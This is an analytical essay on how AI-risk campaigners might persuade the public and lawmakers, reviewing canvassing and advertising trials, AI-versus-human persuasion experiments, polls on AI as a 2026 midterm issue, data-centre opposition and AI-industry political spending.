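| Volunteer's telephone call | 2.3 points | 10–12% | 0.2–0.3 points |
| Paid caller's telephone call | 0.7 points | About 6% | 0.04 points |
| Social-pressure letter | | | 1.4 points |
| Ordinary letter | | | 0.3 points |
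| Text message to a stranger | | | 0.2 points |

Visits work best among people whom campaigners reach, but most people don't answer the door. Across everyone targeted, visits are less effective than a *social-pressure letter*, which typically reminds people that whether they vote is public record. These letters work without a canvasser present, so personal contact may work partly because people feel that somebody will notice what they do. The estimate for letters comes from only five trials, though, and they can make people angry with the sender.

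Every channel with enough trials to compare had a smaller effect in national elections than in minor ones, with reductions ranging from 33% to 76%. Mann and Haenschen think this is partly because other campaigns are contacting the same voters, so each additional contact adds less. AI groups may face the same problem. Someone who has heard about AI agents on the news every night for a month has less to learn from a volunteer than someone who has never heard of them.

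Green and Gerber ranked campaign methods by cost-effectiveness, with doorstep visits first and mass emails and automated calls at the bottom, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's 2004 article *Cost of Door-to-Door Canvassing is $19 Per Vote, Research Finds*. Green calls it a "buyer's illusion" to think that "something that's really, really cheap is going to be cost-effective", according to Columbia Magazine.

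The $19-per-vote figure is badly out of date. With an effect of 3.05 percentage points, canvassers need about 33 conversations to produce one vote, so a campaign would have to spend less than 60 cents on each conversation to match that price. At the assumed $20 per conversation, a vote costs about $660.

Even so, visits raise turnout more per dollar than online advertising does. A vote is permanent once cast, so persistence in the formula is 100%, and $1,000 of conversations produces 1.5 additional votes. The social media campaign that Aggarwal and colleagues studied in 2020 spent $8.9 million on at most two million people, or at least $4.45 each, and raised turnout among Biden supporters by about 0.4 points. Even if everyone it targeted had supported Biden, that would be 0.9 additional votes per $1,000. Visits would still produce more votes per dollar unless each conversation cost more than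 about $34.

Advertising won the first comparison and lost this one largely because the first used the cost of a single 30-second view, while the second used the cost of eight months of advertising. Showing the same people an advertisement many times evidently raises the cost more than the effect. AI campaigners who advertise for months will therefore probably get results closer to those of the 2020 campaign than to the estimate for one view.

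### Friends' faces on Facebook

The most impressive online result comes from a Facebook message that showed people which of their friends had said they voted. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned American Facebook users to three groups on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. One group saw a reminder to vote along with the faces of friends who had clicked a button saying they had voted, another saw only the reminder, and the third saw nothing. Facebook wanted to encourage as many people as possible to vote, so it showed 98% of users the version with faces and left about 600,000 people in each of the other groups, according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*.

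Of the people who saw faces, 20% clicked the button, compared with 18% of those who saw the reminder alone. The researchers also matched about six million users to public voting records. People who saw faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than either those who saw the reminder alone or those who saw nothing, so the reminder alone seems to have had no effect on turnout.

That conclusion about the plain reminder is less certain than it looks. The standard error of each comparison was 0.17 points. The group that saw faces was enormous, so nearly all of this error must come from the smaller groups, and the margin of error on the difference between those two groups is

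1.96 × √(0.17² + 0.17²) = 0.47 points.

The plain reminder could have raised turnout by almost half a point without the experiment detecting it.

In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. The message raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). The researchers didn't test a version without friends' faces, so the evidence that the faces matter still comes from one experiment.

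For each close friend who saw a banner at the top of the page, a person was also about 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote, whether or not they saw the banner themselves. Users had about five close friends each, and Jones and colleagues estimate that the message led to about 90,000 additional votes directly and another 180,000 through friends. They defined close friends as those who interacted most on Facebook, and such friends usually know each other offline too. The most successful online message therefore seems to have worked largely through relationships formed in person.

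If a message cost one cent per person and raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points, each additional vote would cost about $4, far less than with any other method here. But Facebook put this message at the top of the page for nearly every adult user in the country, and it doesn't sell that position to advocacy groups. On a smaller scale, an AI group could show people that others they know have already acted. If Dana, the nurse, opened a page for writing to her member of Congress and saw that three colleagues had already written, she might be more likely to write too. The group would need those colleagues' permission to show their names.

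### The same conversation by telephone or with a video

Kalla and Broockman tested whether canvassers have to be physically present and whether the personal stories have to be their own. In 2016, canvassers in four American cities talked to voters about transgender people. Some exchanged personal stories with voters and showed them a video in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilets until other customers intervened. Others only showed and discussed the video.

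Both versions changed attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, averaged over surveys a week and a month later. Conversations with the video alone took 7.7 minutes, compared with 10.5 for the longer version, and only 12% of voters told a story of their own, compared with 69%. The margin of error was too wide to rule out a meaningful difference between the two versions, but each clearly had some effect.

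This result is useful to AI campaigners, who have few volunteers with a dramatic story to tell. A volunteer could show voters a video of an engineer explaining why they left an AI company, then ask them about it. But the result doesn't show that a video would work online, because a canvasser always played it and discussed it with the voter. Sending the video to a random group of voters without a visit would have shown how much the canvasser added.

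In a separate experiment, callers exchanged stories with people by telephone. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, half the effect at the door. Much of this gap seems to be due to people leaving early. Among those who stayed long enough to say what they thought of the policy, Kalla and Broockman estimate an effect of 0.08 by telephone and 0.10 at the door. A canvasser's presence may help mainly by making it awkward to leave. However, the callers spoke to people who lived outside the canvassing area or hadn't answered the door, so these people may have differed in other ways from those canvassed in person.

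Good listening may matter less than many canvassers believe. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested whether attentive, non-judgemental listening makes someone more persuasive. Nearly 1,500 Americans took part in ten-minute video conversations, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* High-quality listening did not make them more persuasive. Listening could still help at the door, where a voter who feels judged can end the conversation.

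### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues found that in text conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than any group of people they tested. In four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, AIs and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes. They were not told which it was.

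The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, had helped choose the issues and researched them for about eight hours. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers shifted agreement by 6.9 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13.

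The AI systems could write far more than the human debaters in the time available. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it for about eight hours. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a typical AI conversation from 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

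A fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a chat. Some chatted with an AI and others with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. But participants earned about £12 an hour, or £2 for a ten-minute conversation, so the charity would have lost money even with the AI if it had needed to pay people to chat.

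The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

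### Presence and argument

These results are evidence against the idea that people are persuasive simply because they are human. An AI writing at human speed was as persuasive as the best debaters. Most of the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This second finding is weaker evidence because the persuaders chose their own approach.

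The experiments suggest that the AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders because it gave more information. They don't show that tailoring its arguments to each person gave it the advantage, since the human persuaders could also respond to whatever the other person said. Many claims might each persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person, or the number of claims might itself make the case look strong.

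Hackenburg and colleagues did not test physical presence, because every conversation was in text between strangers. A neighbour who knocks on someone's door shows commitment, as a marcher does, but participants couldn't see such commitment because they didn't know whether they were talking to a person. The researchers also paid participants to finish a conversation, so the experiments can't show how many people would talk to a campaign's chatbot for 14 minutes unpaid.

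The text experiments seem to conflict with the immigration canvass, in which arguments without stories had no detectable effect. Timing may explain some of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues first measured opinion immediately after the conversation, whereas Kalla and Broockman waited at least four days, so arguments at the door might have had an effect that disappeared before the first survey. Voters' familiarity with the immigration debate may explain the rest.

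An AI safety group could put a chatbot on its website to answer objections. A 14-minute conversation would probably cost a few pence, compared with about £33 for a canvasser at £140 an hour. The group would have to check what the chatbot told people, because participants in these experiments could hardly tell which claims were accurate. The group would also have to say that the chatbot was an AI, or opponents could reasonably accuse it of the manipulation it warns about. An earlier study found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

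Opponents of the advocacy groups can use chatbots too. Companies that build AI systems decide which positions those systems will argue for, so a campaign to restrict the companies might depend on a tool the companies control.

### How far this carries over to AI risk

The voter turnout trials are most relevant to people who already agree that AI is dangerous but haven't acted. They suggest that a visit from a volunteer is more likely to get these people to act than a text, and that showing them what their friends have done would help. The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to AI advocacy, because nearly everyone knows what voting involves and many people regard it as a duty, while writing to a politician about superintelligence is unfamiliar and has no deadline.

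The prejudice trials show that a short conversation can have effects that last for months, but those conversations mainly changed feelings towards a group. The trials are therefore a weak guide to whether people will come to believe that AI could cause extinction, and a better guide to whether they will start to care about a danger they already accept.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are the most relevant to attitudes to AI policy because they tested arguments about public policy on ordinary people. They suggest that a well-informed conversation can increase someone's support for a policy within 15 minutes, but that most of the change fades within a year unless something reinforces it. None of these studies gives a number that a campaigner could use in the formula for belief in extinction risk.

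### The experiment that would settle it

A trial could get much closer to an answer by recruiting people before deciding how to contact them. People who answer their door differ from people who click on a video, so comparing the two groups directly would confuse the effect of the channel with the type of person it reaches. Researchers could instead invite shoppers or library visitors to take part in a paid study of conversations. Once someone agreed, a computer would assign them by chance to one of five groups:

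- a ten-minute conversation about AI risk with a volunteer in the same room
- the same conversation by text, with one of the same volunteers in another room
- a text conversation with an AI system, labelled as AI
- a ten-minute video that uses the same stories and arguments
- a ten-minute conversation with a volunteer about recycling

Comparing the two groups who talk to volunteers about AI would show the effect of physical presence. Comparing the two text groups would show whether it matters that the persuader is human, and the video group would show whether people need to be able to reply. The recycling group is the control.

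The main outcome should be the number of emails people send to their representative about AI. Six months after the conversation, researchers would give people a general survey with dozens of unrelated questions and, within it, the chance to email their representative about one of several subjects, including a specific limit on the most powerful AI systems. They would also use the survey after one week, three months and six months to ask how likely people think extinction is and which issues matter most to them. This would show separately whether the conversation had changed beliefs, salience or behaviour, and how quickly each effect faded.

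Suppose 5% of the recycling group would send the email and the researchers want to detect a rise to 8%. The sample size formula, with p set to the average of 6.5%, gives about 1,060 people per group, or 5,300 in total. In the immigration canvass, 42% of the people canvassers reached did not complete the final survey. If the same share dropped out here, the researchers would need to start with about 9,100 people.

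This trial would measure the effect per contact and how much of it persists, but not the cost of reaching people who haven't agreed to take part. A group could estimate that separately by recording the hours its canvassers work per full conversation and the amount it pays per person who watches a video to the end.

Volunteers would lead three of the five groups and hold about 5,500 conversations, which would take about 900 hours in total. The 681 people who signed up with PauseAI in one week of September 2026 could do this in about 80 minutes each.

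## How public concern reaches elections and laws

A campaign could persuade thousands more people to email their representatives about AI without changing anything if the representatives saw no risk in ignoring them. In early June 2026, that risk was small. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

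About 2% of voters expected extinction and also gave AI priority. The other 4% who gave AI priority didn't think extinction was likely, so most voters who prioritized AI were probably concerned about something else, such as their jobs.

### Why politicians can ignore a majority

Suppose 60% of the voters in a district want a law requiring safety tests for AI, and 10% oppose it. If one supporter in 100 would switch their vote over it, a representative who votes against the law loses 0.6% of the electorate. If one opponent in ten would switch, perhaps because they work in the industry, a representative who votes for the law loses 1%, so the representative is safer voting against it.

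In an AP-NORC poll in October, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living.

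Voters who want to punish a politician over AI also need a better alternative, and many don't see one. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Dana, the nurse, might vote for her representative even if she thinks he is wrong about AI, because she expects his opponent to be no better.

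Harm that people can see probably does the most to raise an issue's rank. A poll by The Argument found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade didn't show how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans, because it was still hypothetical for most people. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters.

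Conflict between the parties can also make an issue a higher priority for voters by giving them a choice, though it hardens opinion on both sides. News coverage can raise an issue's priority too, but public interest in most of the protest waves that Gethin and Pons studied returned to normal within two weeks. Organised constituents can keep a politician's attention on an issue after news coverage fades.

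### Whether AI moved up the list

By the autumn AI had become a more prominent election issue, but it was still well behind the cost of living. Pollsters asked about AI's importance in such different ways that their results can't show how much it had grown.

| Poll (2026) | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Chose their top two issues | 6% chose AI |
| Emerson, September | Rated a set of issues | AI regulation came just after immigration and gasoline prices |
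| Pew, autumn | Named an issue in their own words | The economy came first, then government ethics with 9% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | Said how much AI mattered to their vote | About a quarter said it was "crucial" |
| NBC exit poll, November | Said how much data centres mattered to their vote | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports the Emerson and Pew results, which suggest that people call AI important when a pollster mentions it but seldom bring it up themselves. If ethics came second with 9%, at most 9% can have named AI.

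The AP Voter Poll interviewed roughly 100,000 midterm voters. Its figure for AI looks four times as high as The Argument's, but voters could call any number of issues crucial. About 9 in 10 said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor (Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026)). When voters had to pick one most important issue, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)), leaving about 3 in 10 for AI and all other issues combined. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC survey had also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

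The NBC figures come from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Other outlets describe the same 56% as voters for whom "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor. If the question combined the two, someone worried only about electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

A pollster could settle this by asking The Argument's question again. Until one does, the safest reading is that AI rose during 2026 from an issue hardly anyone voted on to one that some voters considered, and that data centres account for much of the rise.

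### Letters, meetings and briefings

Campaigners can influence politicians even if AI doesn't decide elections, because politicians also respond to people who contact them. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole tested this in Michigan by randomly choosing which state legislators received telephone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. The estimate is imprecise because Michigan has only 148 state legislators. The result also may not carry over to a pause on AI, which would have wealthy opponents, whereas legislators had little to gain from opposing an anti-bullying bill. Still, the experiment shows that a few calls can sometimes change votes without any change in public opinion.

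Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, says its volunteer lobbying has achieved more than its protests. Outsiders can check some of the results, but they can't tell how much lobbying or protests contributed to them. In August 2025, for example, 60 British parliamentarians publicly signed an open letter, released by PauseAI's British branch, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI had protested outside the company's London office over the same complaint two months earlier, and that protest may have helped to win the signatures.

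Outsiders can check the names of ControlAI's supporters in the British parliament, but not how much its professional briefings helped persuade them. Signing a statement is also easy for a lawmaker. A better measure would be how many of them later propose an amendment to restrict superintelligence, or defy their party to vote for restrictions.

A professional can answer technical questions that most volunteers can't, but a volunteer who lives in the district can vote there. A group could easily send both to the same meeting. Dana could say why she is worried and how she votes, and the professional could answer questions about training methods.

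### Polls for politicians to read

Groups also commission polls to show lawmakers what voters want, and this can influence how lawmakers vote. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent randomly selected state legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

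The legislators had a neutral survey of their own district, whereas AI polls are often national and lawmakers can choose among polls from different sponsors. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that respondents in political battlegrounds favoured a new federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety test. The article predicted that the survey would put pressure on lawmakers. TechNet (2025), an industry trade association, asked 1,978 registered voters about a single national standard for AI, and 69% said it was important so that start-ups could compete with bigger companies. That result is useful to companies that want Congress to override state laws, but many of the 69% may not have realised that a national standard could do that.

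A lawmaker who has misjudged what voters believe can find out from a poll, but the poll won't make those voters care about the issue. If the lawmaker's staff think inflation will decide the election, the lawmaker may accept the poll's results and still do nothing.

### Why data centres bring people out

Opposition to local data centres grew quickly in 2026. In February and March, 49% of adults opposed new ones in their area, 21% supported them and 30% took neither side, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that opposition had reached 61% by summer. In a Gallup poll, 48% were *strongly* opposed (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). Strong feeling matters more to a politician than the overall percentage because it better indicates that people will turn up to a meeting.

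Residents know which local officials to lobby, as they did in Seattle, and can see within months whether they have won. A small group also matters more in a local election. One hundred angry neighbours equal 5% of the votes for a council member who won with 2,000, but less than 0.06% of the votes for a member of Congress who won with 180,000. PBS News showed residents of one New Jersey town telling officials to end a project, resign or face legal action.

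Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centres on November ballots in ten states, including 21 in Ohio, and voters approved all but one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Another tracker had 33 passing or leading on election night, with about a dozen still uncounted. These totals combine bans, temporary pauses and non-binding advisory votes. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by survey researchers, even includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage.

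The same researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres in August, and 65% opposed having one nearby. When respondents answered in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A campaigner against superintelligence could find allies at a council hearing on a data centre, but most people there would have come for other reasons. If the council rejects the data centre, the company can also build in another state.

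Strong opposition made some politicians change their position. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the epicentre of AI development. As the backlash grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. When the advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still coming through, the state shut down its automatic permit system, Nazzaro and Frazin report. If no one had checked, the promise might have satisfied voters while construction continued.

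### Money from both sides

Two networks of political committees, both funded largely by people or companies in the AI industry, spent more than $110 million on the midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, spent more than $63 million by its own count (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026)). Anthropic gave half the donations to Public First Action, part of the Public First network, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic also builds frontier AI, so the spending was partly a contest between rival companies.

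Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, and 10 (59%) won. Leading the Future gave mostly to candidates who were likely to win anyway, so these rates don't show which network spent its money better. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED, reports that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost.

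Both networks concentrated on primaries. They spent $50.7 million there, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future thought money did more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. The canvassing trials also found more persuasion in primaries, but the advertising experiments did not.

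The best-known primary was in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, ran for Congress. Leading the Future's network spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost in June even though his side spent more, so money alone can't explain the result, but his defeat could still deter other legislators from writing similar laws. It also mobilised opponents of Leading the Future, including OpenAI employees, whose strong objections led Greg Brockman, the company's president, to withdraw a planned second donation of $25 million to the group.

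Money seems to buy access to politicians more reliably than it buys their support for a policy. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked congressional offices to meet some of its members. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if the office had learned that the members were donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who then won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of the Leading the Future network, called for federal guardrails.

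### What the midterms showed

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate on 3 November, and several of their winning candidates had campaigned against the AI industry or its data centres.

| Contest | How AI entered it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown attacked Jon Husted over tax breaks for data centres | Brown won |
| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on building data centres | Hinojosa beat Abbott |
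| South Carolina, Senate | Committees linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| Colorado, 8th House district | Manny Rutinel campaigned on his record of regulating AI | Rutinel won |
| California, House seat | Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |

All five winners in the table were Democrats in a year when Democrats did well across the country, so AI may not have decided their races. About two thirds of voters blamed Trump's policies for inflation. Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points, and a swing that large must have had causes besides a few million dollars from the AI industry. The AP Voter Poll is strong evidence against one analyst's comment to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

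Talking Points Memo's contributors found that opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and that opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after they accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won votes, or people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the candidates' view of data centres. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but voted Republican anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which suggests that the issue was a weak reason to switch.

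Trust in the parties had begun to shift slightly on data centres. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports that in an October poll for CNBC, 32% of voters trusted Democrats more on expanding data centres, 24% trusted Republicans more and 27% chose neither party.

Extinction played a much smaller part in the campaign than electricity and jobs did. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did raise it in a victory speech, saying that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their AI could wipe people out. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes several politicians who took the election results as a mandate to confront the industry. If enough members of Congress believe that Republicans lost seats because of AI, they may vote accordingly, even if the losses had other causes.

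### Whether opinion has caused a law

The local ballot measures on data centres are a clear case of public opinion becoming law, at least where the vote was binding. Legislators make the laws on the most powerful AI systems, and the effect of public opinion on their decisions is much harder to separate from other influences.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed Wiener's next bill on catastrophic risk, SB 53, a year later. Pew's national figure for public concern hardly changed between those dates, so public opinion probably did not make the difference.

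The bill changed much more than public opinion did between Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Public support may have made the bill safer to sign, and Wiener might never have tried again without it. But voters had also supported regulation in 2024, so their support can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other.

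In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI regulations for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In a Quinnipiac poll in April, 69% of Americans had said they wanted more regulation of AI, so the Senate vote matched public opinion and the House vote went against it.

In the meantime, more opponents had noticed the ban. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected to losing their powers, and child safety groups campaigned against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a weaker version and then abandoned it. Once that deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it, so the 99 votes are a greatly inflated measure of the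 opposition. Public opinion probably helped by making the ban awkward to defend, but most of the visible pressure came from organised groups with their own reasons to object.

Stopping a bill is also easier than passing one. In CNBC's October poll, 52% of voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress adopts safety rules, while 32% wanted them to continue to avoid falling behind China. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Even with Democrats in control of both houses, strict federal rules would need some Republican votes and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.
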